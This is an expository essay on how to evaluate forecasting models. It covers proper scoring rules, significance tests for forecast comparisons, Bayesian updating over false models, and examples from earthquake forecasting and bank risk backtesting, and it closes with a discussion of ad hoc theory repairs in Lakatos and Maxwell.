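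A scoring rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 60% chance of a cold winter, and her score is the probability she gave to what happens. If she reports 60%, she expects to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.6. The log score removes this incentive. Her expected log score is −0.67 if she reports 60%, −0.98 if she reports 90%, and minus infinity if she reports 100%.

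A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow distribution Q, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases. A model that forecast only mild winters may have a better average score than one that also forecast severe winters, because mild winters are easier to forecast.

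When a forecast is a single number, the best number to report depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the operator gives next year's consumption a 60% chance of being 190 gigawatt-hours and a 40% chance of being 160. She minimises her expected squared error by reporting the mean, 178, and her expected absolute error by reporting the median, 190. Asking for her "best forecast" without naming a score is therefore ambiguous.

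Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, recommend out-of-sample accuracy to political scientists as an impartial way to compare competing theories. It has a clear advantage over fit to the data that researchers used to build the models, because a model with many adjustable parameters can fit accidents in those data. But the comparison is impartial only once people have agreed on a score, and the choice of score can decide which model wins. Suppose two models make these absolute errors over four years:

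| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.75 | 16.75 |

Model B does better on absolute error, but model A does better on squared error, because squaring makes the error of 8 count 64 times as much as an error of 1.

### Valid scores that disagree

Squared error suits forecasts of the mean and absolute error suits forecasts of the median, which might explain this reversal. A score suits the mean, or is "consistent" for it in statisticians' terms, if no other forecast has a better expected score than the mean. Infinitely many scores meet this condition, so agreeing to forecast the mean and use only scores that suit it might not prevent a reversal.

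One of them is y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which applies to positive quantities and depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. Suppose the operator also supplies a village, and two models forecast the same amounts every year:

| | Actual use | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Town | 176 | 176 | 166 |
| Mean squared error | | 12.5 | 50 |
| Mean ratio score (lower is better) | | 0.15 | 0.0009 |

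Model C wins by squared error, because its error of 5 is smaller than model D's error of 10. Model D wins by the ratio score, because model C forecast only half of the village's use. If consumption stays the same, neither result will change, however many years she observes. A correct model would forecast 10 and 176 and win under either score, so the two scores differ only in how they rank the false models.

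Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proved that all valid scores will rank two forecasts in the same way, given enough data, if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Neither forecast contains errors from estimating a model's parameters.
- Both models are correctly specified, which means that some setting of their parameters gives the true mean for the information they use.

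If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. The same holds for forecasts of the median and for probability forecasts with proper scores. Refuted models are known to be misspecified, so their ranking may depend on the score.

Even without misspecification, the ranking of two forecasters can depend on the score because they have different information. In one of Patton's examples, both forecasters use their information perfectly. One observes a signal that raises or lowers the outcome by 1 with equal probability. The other observes a warning of a crisis, which has a 5% chance of occurring and lowers the outcome by 5. The crisis forecaster does better under valid scores that put more weight on low values, and the other forecaster does better under those that put more weight on high values.

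Patton also compared a false model with a correct one on 10,000 simulated values that behave somewhat like US inflation. The false model forecast that each value would equal the previous one. The correct model had the right form, but he had to estimate its six parameters from the latest 100 values. The false model had the lower squared error, but the correct model did better under some other valid scores. So even if one of the available models is true, a false one may predict better until there are enough data to estimate the true model's parameters accurately. This is another reason not to eliminate a model merely because it is false.

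Proper scores for probabilities can also rank forecasters differently. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and the tournament Metaculus uses the log score. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them a 95% chance and the tenth a 1% chance, while a second gave each of them 65%. The first has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.12, where lower is better), but the second has the better log score (−0.43 against −0.51, where higher is better) because the log score counts the 1% forecast much more heavily.

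A cautious forecaster could refuse to rank two methods unless one is better under every valid score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls this dominance, and *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) provides statistical tests for it. When one method dominates, forecasters don't need to agree on a score, but often neither method dominates and the two go unranked. Kuipers's definition has the same weakness because it makes the same demand of facts that dominance makes of scores.

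### A vague model that its own record never refutes

Scores help most when a refuted model competes with one that is unrefuted because it predicts very little. Suppose the operator sorts past daily peaks in demand into 100 equally common bands. A vague model gives each band a 1% chance every day. A sharp model uses the weather forecast to pick nine bands each morning, gives each 10%, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 91. The operator follows both models for 60 days, during which the peaks fall evenly across the 100 bands.

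The vague model passes any test that only compares each band's observed frequency with the forecast 1%. If the sharp model were right, the outcome would fall outside its nine bands on about six days. This happened on 15 days. The model gives a chance of about one in 1,500 of 15 or more such days, so it fails at a threshold of one in a thousand.

The log scores are:

- The vague model scores ln 0.01 = −4.61 every day.
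- The sharp model scores ln 0.10 = −2.30 on each of the 45 days when it is right.
- On each of its 15 misses it scores ln(0.10/91) = −6.81.
- Its average is therefore (45 × −2.30 + 15 × −6.81)/60 = −3.43.

The sharp model's logarithmic score is better by 1.17 a day. Over the 60 days, it gave the actual sequence of bands a probability about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> times as high as the vague model did. It would still have scored better if it had missed on 30 days, five times as many as it forecast.

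Someone who always prefers an unrefuted model to a refuted one would choose the vague model. Kuipers's definition would favour neither, because the sharp model has 15 problems that the vague model lacks, if each miss counts as a problem, but its forecasts on the other 45 days were far more informative. The log score gives the sensible answer because it measures the probability a model gave to what happened, not just whether the model was ever wrong.

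A falsificationist could answer that the vague model has in fact been refuted. It implies that the peak will fall in the sharp model's nine bands on about 5.4 of the 60 days, but it did so on 45. That is true, but the operator would not have thought of this test without the sharp model, and the vague model's own record does not show that anyone could do better.

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration (statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes) from sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are). They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A forecast based only on long-run frequencies is calibrated by construction but often not sharp. The sharp model is not calibrated, since it put 90% on bands that were right only 75% of the time. If it had put 75% on them, its score would have averaged −3.34 over the same days. The refutation therefore shows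 the operator how to correct the sharp model, but it is no reason to prefer the vague one.

The result depends on the sharp model giving some probability to every band. If it had put all its probability on its nine bands, the first miss would have given it a score of minus infinity, and the vague model would have won.

### Whether a difference exceeds chance

A model can also have the better average by luck. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of whether two forecasts have the same expected score. It works as follows:

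- For each case, subtract one model's score from the other's.
- Calculate the average of these differences.
- Estimate the standard error of that average, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance. If the differences are independent, this is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases.
- Divide the average by its standard error.

If the expected scores are equal and there are many cases, the test statistic falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The standard error must allow for any correlation between score differences in neighbouring periods, which is usually present when forecasts are made several periods ahead.

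For the sharp and vague models, the average difference is 1.17, which is about 4.6 times its standard error of about 0.25, so chance is a poor explanation of the sharp model's lead. For the four-year records of models A and B, the same ratio is only 0.14 for absolute error, where model B leads, and 0.49 for squared error, where model A leads. Neither lead is evidence of a real difference, because both ratios are well below the 1.96 threshold, and even that threshold is too lenient for so few cases. The operator should collect more data before arguing about which score to use.

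This test only compares the models, so they do not need to be true. It gives the operator one way to decide when a lead is "sufficiently confirmed", a question that Kuipers leaves open. But a ratio within ±1.96 does not show that the models are equally good, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

Patton's study of US inflation forecasts shows that even a long record may not reveal which forecaster is best. He compared forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters, a survey of consumers and the Federal Reserve's staff, using quarterly data from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff did best and consumers worst, but some other valid scores reversed the order. However, Diebold-Mariano tests found no significant difference between the professionals and either of the other two, even though the longer comparison had 136 observations.

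Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, extended this kind of test to forecasts from misspecified models with estimated parameters. Their framework can also test whether something the forecaster already knows helps predict which method will do better next time. For example, the operator could test whether the household model does better when builders have announced a new estate, even if the trend model does better on average.

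Comparing more models makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If the operator runs independent tests of 20 models against her current one and all of them are equally good, the chance that at least one difference passes the 5% threshold is about 64%. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, developed tests that control for this when researchers compare many forecasters, variables and periods.

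### Choosing the score from the use

A significance test cannot determine which score to use, because the operator has to choose a score before she can calculate the differences. Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, argues that the log score is the natural choice for probability models. The expected difference between two models' log scores equals the difference in their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Betancourt singles out this divergence because it requires no further assumptions about the outcomes, such as how far apart two outcomes are.

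This would suit a realist who wants to know which of two false models is closer to the truth. It also avoids David Miller's objection about language, because renaming the outcomes does not change their probabilities. But the log score gives no credit for probability placed near the actual outcome. Suppose two forecasts each give 176 gigawatt-hours a 5% chance. The first puts the remaining 95% on values between 170 and 182, and the second puts it on values between 90 and 110. If the town uses 176, both score ln 0.05 = −3.00, though the operator would much rather have had the first. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a proper score that depends on distance, the continuous ranked probability score, but using it means deciding that distance matters.

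The operator can make that decision by working out what her errors cost. Suppose each gigawatt-hour she buys and doesn't need costs her 1 unit, and each one she is short costs 3, because she has to buy it at the last minute. If model A's four forecasts were all too high and model B's were all too low, following A would have cost 12 units and following B 33. If A's were all too low and B's all too high, A would have cost 36 and B 11. Absolute and squared error both ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low, but in this example that determines which model is better.

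Given these costs, she should buy an amount that she thinks has a 75% chance of being enough, because at that point the expected cost of buying slightly more equals the expected saving. She should therefore ask her forecasters for that amount. A forecast of the mean, even an accurate one, would usually lead her to buy the wrong amount.

Patton recommends that anyone who commissions forecasts announce the exact score in advance, not just ask for a mean or a median. Forecasters who know their models are imperfect can then fit them so that the errors fall where they matter least. He adds that fitting a model to the announced score is not always best in small samples, because another method may estimate the parameters more precisely.

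Two users can therefore rank the same models differently without either being mistaken. An official who wants a small average error might choose model B, while an engineer whose equipment fails if demand exceeds the forecast by more than 5 gigawatt-hours should choose model A. Anyone who publishes a single ranking needs to state which use it is for.

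## Whether the best available model is good enough

The grid operator can use a score that reflects her costs to find which model is cheaper to follow, but even that model may be too inaccurate to run a grid on. A comparative test shows only which of two models predicted the data better, so she also needs an absolute test, which checks whether a single model is compatible with the data.

### The best of a bad lot

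Van Fraassen pressed this difficulty in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) against inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available theory explains the evidence best. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- People can choose only among theories that somebody has thought of.
- The true theory may not be one of them.
- The best available theory may then be merely the best of a bad lot.
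- So anyone who believes the best theory needs a further reason to think that the truth is among those available.

The reply that trained scientists tend to think of good theories needs its own evidence, and it doesn't help someone who knows that all her candidate models have failed.

The objection as it stands mostly doesn't apply to Kuipers's Rule of Success, which doesn't tell anyone to believe the winning model. But the objection also applies to relying on a model. In year 6, the trend model beat the household model because the outcome missed the top of the trend model's range by 10% and the top of the household model's range by 60%. The trend model would also have won with a miss of 50%, so winning did little to limit how wrong it could be.

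### Near-certainty about a false model

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the only available models give heads a chance of 60% and 90%. A statistician who doesn't know the true chance gives each model a prior probability of one half. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets 700 heads. By Bayes's theorem, she should multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other:

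(0.6/0.9)<sup>700</sup> × (0.4/0.1)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>57</sup>

The posterior probability of the 60% model is therefore almost exactly 1. But that model predicts about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5, so the observed 700 is about 6.5 standard deviations too high. Under the 60% model, the chance of 700 heads or more is about one in 30 billion. Its posterior probability is high only because the 90% model's prediction was even worse, off by 21 standard deviations.

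The calculation is correct, given the assumption that one of the two models is true. If the statistician forgets that assumption, she will expect between 570 and 630 heads in the next 1,000 tosses and will almost certainly be wrong.

Her near-certainty also depends on which models she listed. If she had included a 70% model with a prior probability of only one in a million, it would have ended up about 4,800 times as probable as the 60% model. Adding "none of the above" to the list wouldn't help, because that hypothesis gives no definite probability to 700 heads. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, add that even if such a probability could be calculated, including it would generally change the results substantially.

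### Where Bayesian updating leads when every model is false

The statistician Robert Berk published a general account of such cases in 1966. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the operator met as the quantity behind the log score. If outcome x has true probability q(x) and the model gives it p(x), the divergence of the model from the truth is

D = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero only if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and it is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. For the coin:

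- The 60% model has D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022.
- The 90% model has D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154.

If D* is the smallest divergence among the models, then under fairly mild conditions the posterior probability of any model with a larger divergence D shrinks roughly in proportion to e<sup>−n(D − D*)</sup>, where n is the number of observations. Here D − D* is about 0.132, so after 1,000 tosses the 90% model's odds have shrunk by a factor of e<sup>132</sup>, which is the 2 × 10<sup>57</sup> above. The posterior therefore concentrates on the model nearest the truth, even if that model is far from it.

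This helps evaluationists, since updating picks out the best of the false models without assuming that it is true. But "nearest" here means having the smallest divergence from the true distribution. If the coin landed heads 76% of the time, the 90% model would be closer to the true chance, but the posterior would settle on the 60% model, which has the smaller divergence (0.057 against 0.082). Gelman and Shalizi warn that the favoured model may give inaccurate values for the quantities scientists care about, and may not even predict best.

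Updating can also fail to settle on either model. Suppose the coin is fair and the two models give heads 40% and 60%. They are equally wrong, and the odds between them are 1.5 raised to the power of the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of 20 gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1. More than half of all runs of 1,000 tosses end with a difference at least that large in either direction, so the statistician will usually end up nearly certain of one model, with no good reason to favor it. If she keeps tossing, she will eventually become nearly certain of the other.

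### Severe tests and comparative evidence

Mayo objects to purely comparative accounts of evidence because a hypothesis can win a comparison without passing a severe test. A test of a model is severe if it would very probably have exposed an error in the model if there were one. The comparison with the 90% model was not a severe test of the 60% model, because the 60% model wins whenever fewer than about 77% of the tosses are heads. It would almost certainly have won even if the true chance of heads were 70%, 50% or 10%. Checking whether the number of heads falls between 570 and 630 is a much more severe test, because a coin with a 70% chance of heads has less than one chance in a million of passing.

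The statistician Richard Royall defended the comparative view in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). On his account, data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. He separated what the data show from what to believe and what to do. The 700 heads are thus overwhelming evidence for the 60% model over the 90% model, but this doesn't imply that anyone should believe the 60% model.

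Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) that an improbable result is evidence against a hypothesis only if some rival makes the result more probable, since even a true model can produce improbable results. A comparativist can therefore say that 700 heads count against the 60% model only because everyone can think of the 70% model, which makes that result 2.4 billion times as probable.

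Betancourt argues that modellers have no proper alternative against which to calibrate a significance test, because they cannot describe everything outside their own set of models. Kullback-Leibler divergence also has no natural threshold below which a model counts as valid, although the difference between two models' divergences is meaningful.

Mayo can reply that comparison makes it too easy to find a winner. After the tosses, somebody could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. Under this hypothesis the data have a probability of 1, about 10<sup>265</sup> times their probability under the true 70% model. Royall would accept that the data favour the hypothesis and say that we disbelieve it for other reasons. For Mayo, it has not passed a test, because whoever proposed it would have proposed a perfectly fitting hypothesis for any sequence.

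This example shows that a likelihood ratio can mislead if someone chooses a hypothesis to fit the data, though comparing the models on later tosses would remove the problem. Sober's argument is harder to answer as a point about evidence, but it does not imply that one needs a rival model before doing an absolute test. The statistician could see that 700 was far outside the 60% model's range before she had a better number, and the size and direction of the miss would help her find one.

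### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi defend this way of working for Bayesian statistics, which people often present as a method for calculating how probable each model is. They object that this requires a list of models that includes the truth, and that in the social sciences they have never seen a model that comes close. They use Bayesian methods to fit a model and then check it by a procedure that does not depend on its being true:

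- Fit the model to the data.
- Use the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size.
- Choose a feature of the data that matters for the intended use.
- See whether the real data look unusual among the simulations in that respect.

Whether a model passes a check depends on which feature of the data is checked. Suppose a tossing machine tends to repeat its last result but still produces 70% heads overall. A model of independent tosses with a 70% chance of heads would pass a check on the number of heads but fail a check on how often the result changes from one toss to the next. The model predicts about 420 changes in 1,000 tosses, and the machine would produce fewer. This failure would matter to someone betting on the next toss, though it might not matter much to someone betting on the total over many tosses.

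Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American states. They first fitted the usual model, in which redistricting shifts a state's bias towards one party by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, they saw that bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They then let the slope of this relationship differ between the two groups of states, and found that redistricting mainly reduced bias towards either party. They had no rival model in mind when they found the misfit, and comparing two versions of the constant-shift model would not have revealed it.

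Gelman and Shalizi assume that their models are false, and test them to learn how they fail and whether the failures would spoil the conclusions they want to draw. With enough data, any false model will fail. After a million tosses of the 70% coin, a model that gave heads a 69.8% chance would miss by about 4.4 standard deviations, although hardly anyone would need a better one. Gelman and Shalizi follow Mayo in holding that passing a check is informative only if the check was severe.

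Gelman and Shalizi also prefer not to choose between two models when both might be partly right. Political scientists had compared a model in which people vote for the party closest to their views with one in which they prefer parties on their side of an issue, especially those far from the centre. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a larger model that allows for both motives. This resembles Kuipers's advice to seek a synthesis when each theory has successes the other lacks, although their reasoning differs from his. They accept that probabilities calculated for false models can be useful for prediction, provided nobody takes them too seriously.

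### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have used both kinds of test on the same forecasts. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project (RELM) planned to test each model's consistency with observed earthquakes and to compare every pair of models, as its designers explained in *Earthquake likelihood model testing*. A forecast gives the number of earthquakes to expect in each small area and range of magnitudes. Two of the consistency tests are:

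- The number test, which asks whether the total number of earthquakes is plausible under the forecast.
- The likelihood test, which simulates earthquakes from the forecast and asks whether the probability it gives to the real ones is unusually low.

The comparisons use information gain, which is essentially the difference between two forecasts' log scores, divided by the number of earthquakes.

A forecast that fails a consistency test can still be more useful than one that passes. Suppose 31 earthquakes occur in a region of 1,000 equal areas. Forecast A has an expected total of 31, spread evenly. Forecast B has an expected total of only 20, but 16 of those are in 100 areas where 25 of the 31 earthquakes occur. If the number of earthquakes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the chance of 31 or more under forecast B is only about 1.3%. Forecast B therefore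 fails a two-sided number test at the 5% level, which forecast A easily passes. But forecast B has an information gain of about 1.3 per earthquake over forecast A, so it is far better at showing where to reinforce buildings.

The RELM experiment tested 17 earthquake forecasts for California from 2006 to 2011, a period in which 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that the best forecast came from Helmstetter and colleagues, who had estimated future rates by smoothing the locations of past earthquakes as small as magnitude 2. According to *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (2010), most of the models were consistent with the data available by then, so the consistency tests alone would have left seismologists with many models and no way to choose between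 them.

A model can also pass an overall test despite a fault in one part. Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades (2010), in *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts*, showed that a forecast may look consistent with the earthquakes overall even though its map is inconsistent with where they happened. They recommended testing each part of a forecast separately.

The way a model fails can show what kind of model should replace it. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) describes a five-year forecast that seismologists tuned to maximise its likelihood and then tested on 24 overlapping past periods. The number test rejected it in periods that included the large Landers earthquake of 1992, when there were more earthquakes than forecast, and in a few periods during the quiet years around 2000, when there were fewer. Raising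 or lowering the average rate could not have corrected both errors. The failures suggest replacing the constant-rate model with one that allows for clusters, such as the aftershocks of a large earthquake.

RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), ran 27 such time-varying models in California between 2007 and 2018, producing 51,625 next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 21 of these models against earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Only two models were consistent with the total number of earthquakes under a number test that assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 were under a test that used a distribution with a larger variance.

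One model shows why the results differ so much. It forecast 678 earthquakes over the whole period, and 579 occurred. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 678 has a standard deviation of 26, so the forecast missed by 3.8 standard deviations. But earthquakes cluster, so their number varies more than a Poisson distribution allows. The Poisson assumption was therefore a faulty auxiliary assumption in the test, and Bayona and colleagues had good reason to replace it. Replacing it made the test less severe, though, because a model can pass with larger errors when the distribution is wider.

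On the days of four major earthquakes or swarms, every available model predicted too few earthquakes. In the two weeks after three of them, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts. Emergency planners can therefore put some trust in these models after a large earthquake has begun a sequence, but cannot rely on them to warn that one is coming. Comparing the models with each other would not reveal this weakness, because they all failed on the same days.

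Fifteen of the 21 models passed the location test. Versions of two long-established types, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) and Short-Term Earthquake Probability models, were among the most consistent. Agencies in several countries already use both types for public forecasts. ETAS also outperformed two newer neural-network models in consistency tests reported in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024). Three other neural models were left out of these tests because simulating earthquakes from them was too slow.

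Bayona and colleagues use a constant-rate model for comparison. It has outperformed others of its kind in California for 15 years, but by design it cannot raise its forecast after a large earthquake. That may not matter for planning building codes, but someone deciding whether to send rescuers into a damaged building should use a different class of model.

### Bank risk models

Banks must hold capital against investment losses, and many use their own models to calculate how much. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, usually the worst 2.5%. Regulators check a value-at-risk model by counting the days on which losses exceeded its forecasts. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call this a traditional backtest, whose null hypothesis is that the bank's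 procedure is correct. A comparative backtest checks whether the bank's model has a better average score than a standard one.

A bank can pass a traditional backtest with a poor model. It could forecast the same value at risk every day, at a level that losses exceed on 1% of days in the long run. Losses would exceed the forecast as often as they should, but the forecast would be too high in calm markets and too low in a crisis. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated a similar situation and found that a simplistic model passed the traditional test although a more informative one was available. They explain that such a test evaluates a forecast only relative to the information used to make it. Nolde and Ziegel add that this kind of test gives banks an incentive to find the model that requires the least capital and still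 passes.

A worse model can also pass a backtest by a wider margin than a better one. Nolde and Ziegel simulated 5,000 days of returns from a known process and compared nine methods with the best possible forecasts. Losses exceeded one misspecified model's value-at-risk forecasts on exactly 1% of days, and exceeded the best possible forecasts on 0.9%. The misspecified model therefore got a higher p-value in the simple backtest (1.00 against 0.36), though both passed. The scores correctly ranked the best possible forecasts (first) above the misspecified model (fifth).

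They then applied six methods to the NASDAQ share index from 1971 to 2016, which gave 10,920 daily forecasts. Each method first estimates the market's volatility, assuming that daily shocks follow either a normal distribution or a skewed one with more extreme values. It then estimates the largest losses from that distribution, from past shocks, or from a formula for extreme values. The table gives joint results for value at risk and expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure. The simple test checks whether the errors average to zero over all days, and the general test weights the days by the forecasts and the estimated volatility.

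| Assumed shocks | Source of extreme losses | Simple test, p-value | General test, p-value | Rank under two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Same distribution | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6, 6 |
| Normal | Past shocks | 0.022 | 0.035 | 4, 4 |
| Normal | Extreme-value formula | 0.261 | 0.015 | 1, 2 |
| Skewed | Same distribution | 0.001 | 0.248 | 5, 5 |
| Skewed | Past shocks | 0.139 | 0.067 | 3, 3 |
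| Skewed | Extreme-value formula | 0.327 | 0.117 | 2, 1 |

The normal model with the extreme-value formula fails the general test, yet it ranks first under one score and second under the other. It does better than the skewed model based on past shocks, which passes both tests. Nolde and Ziegel call this puzzling but not in conflict with the theory. They suggest that the test is sensitive to the assumed distribution of shocks, while the scores are sensitive to the method for extreme losses. The differences are small (1.6560 against 1.6582 under one score), so the ranking is weak evidence that the refuted model is better. The result does show that an absolute test and a comparative test can respond to different faults in the same model.

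Nolde and Ziegel recommend that regulators first test a bank's model for calibration and compare it with a standard model only if it passes. A traditional backtest passes a model unless the data show that it is wrong, but in a comparative backtest regulators can require the data to show that the bank's model is better than the standard one. Both tests need long records, however. In the simulations, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 observations, or about four years of trading.

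This sequence is a limited form of the Rule of Elimination, since a model that fails the first test never reaches the comparison. It is practical for banks because, if a bank's model fails, regulators require the bank to calculate its capital by a standard formula, which doesn't need a forecast. The electricity operator has no such formula. Sometimes no model would reach the comparison, as when all six methods failed the general test for another risk measure, the expectile. Someone who still needed a forecast would then have to use a model that had failed.

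### Using the two tests together

For someone without a fallback, it makes more sense to use comparative tests to choose among the available models for now, and absolute tests to decide how far to trust the chosen model and whether to look for another. The operator could buy electricity on the trend model's forecast because it has cost her less than the household model, but keep a larger reserve than its stated range suggests because consumption has gone above that range. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, or in years when new estates open, she also has a reason to spend money on a replacement.

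A model's user has to decide in advance how large an error she can tolerate, because a statistical threshold can't determine this. An engineer whose equipment can't cope with large errors should look for a new model if such errors happen even occasionally. An official who needs only a rough annual budget could keep the same model for years. A statistical test alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep searching, because a model can fail with a very large sample even when its errors are tolerable, or pass with six observations even when they aren't.

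A strict falsificationist would accept much of this, since she has always recommended absolute tests. But she would deny that a refuted model can be good enough to make the search for a new theory unnecessary. Her aim is truth and not tolerable accuracy, so a convincing refutation is already a reason to search, however small the error. If she follows David Miller, who gives past success no weight, she would also reject the comparative tests. In the coin example, after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, she would see no point in calculating how far the 60% model is ahead of the 90% model. She would discard both and propose a third.

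## Predictions made in advance and repairs made afterwards

Someone who proposes a third model has usually seen where the first two failed and can build the new one to avoid those failures. The easiest way is to keep a refuted model and add an exception or an adjustable number for each wrong prediction. The repaired model then has a better record than the original, but it may be no better at forecasting next year.

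### Repairs and Lakatos's test

The grid operator's trend model missed years 3 and 6. Suppose consumption was 20 gigawatt-hours above the middle of its range in year 3 and 26 above in year 6, and that developers completed 5,000 homes in year 3, 6,500 in year 6 and none in the other years. She could repair the model in two ways:

- The exception repair adds 20 gigawatt-hours in year 3, 26 in year 6 and nothing in any other year.
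- The estate repair adds 4 megawatt-hours, a household's average annual use, for each home completed that year.

Either repair removes both misses, but only the estate repair changes any forecast. If developers complete 3,000 homes in year 7, the model with that repair predicts consumption 12 gigawatt-hours above the trend.

Lakatos judged repairs by the new predictions they add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called a research programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observations confirm such predictions. The exception repair is neither. The estate repair is theoretically progressive, but the operator must wait for another estate before learning whether it is also empirically progressive. Astronomers added a planet to explain the orbit of Uranus,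 and this repair proved progressive in both senses when they found Neptune. Leverrier's repair for Mercury also predicted a new planet, but nobody found it.

Philosophers call a repair ad hoc if its only purpose seems to be to rescue a theory, but they disagree about what is wrong with that. For Popper, the fault is that nobody can test the repair independently of the difficulty it removes. Elie Zahar, who worked in Lakatos's tradition, added that a repair can be ad hoc because no observation has confirmed its new predictions, or because it does not fit the guiding ideas of the research programme. Some chemists thought that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When others found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the chemists who believed in phlogiston proposed that it has negative weight. This fitted the measurements but conflicted with their other beliefs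 about matter.

Einstein criticised Lorentz's contraction hypothesis as ad hoc. It was not ad hoc by Popper's definition, because Kennedy and Thorndike later found a way to test it. Some philosophers think that people who call a repair ad hoc are really expressing doubt about the theory it is meant to save, in this case the ether theory.

Kuipers's definition of success is more lenient than Lakatos's test. It ranks the exception repair above the original trend model, since the repaired model has two fewer problems and the same successes. This ranking is harmless in itself, because the two models make the same forecasts for year 7, but it would mislead the operator if he or she took the six-year record as evidence that the repaired model will do better from now on.

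### Maxwell's objection to success as the only rule

A repair can also add false claims about cases that nobody has tested. Maxwell (2005), in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, gives examples using Newton's theory. Physicists have tested the theory on only a tiny fraction of the systems it covers, so one can change the law arbitrarily for any of the others. In one example, gravity makes 1,000-ton gold spheres repel each other in a vacuum in outer space, within a region ten miles across. Nobody has observed such spheres, so the altered theory fits the evidence exactly as well as Newton's.

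Maxwell's patchwork replaces each of Newton's failed predictions with what observers found. One can make a more successful rival by adding to it an unrelated claim that will probably pass a test. The result would pass even Lakatos's test, unless he also required a repair to fit the programme's guiding ideas.

Some rivals of this kind are less silly. In 1890 Maurice Levy combined two changes to Newton's law, modelled on changes Weber and Riemann had proposed to the law of electric force. His theory kept Newton's successes, gave the right orbit for Mercury and made new predictions for similar systems. According to Maxwell, nobody, including Levy, took it seriously.

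Maxwell's argument is:

- For any accepted physical theory, one can construct a disunified rival with greater empirical success.
- Physicists ignore such rivals.
- So they do not choose theories by empirical success alone.
- By always ignoring disunified theories, they assume that the universe is such that no seriously disunified theory is true.

Maxwell wants physicists to state openly the assumption behind their preference for unified theories, because it may be false in its present form and they can improve it only if they examine it. Popper later required a new theory to start from a "simple, new, and powerful, unifying idea". Maxwell replies that this requirement rests on the same assumption, which Popper does not acknowledge. One could object that physicists prefer unified theories only as a working policy. Maxwell answers that if they rejected every theory without atoms, however successful,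 they would clearly be assuming that the universe is made of atoms.

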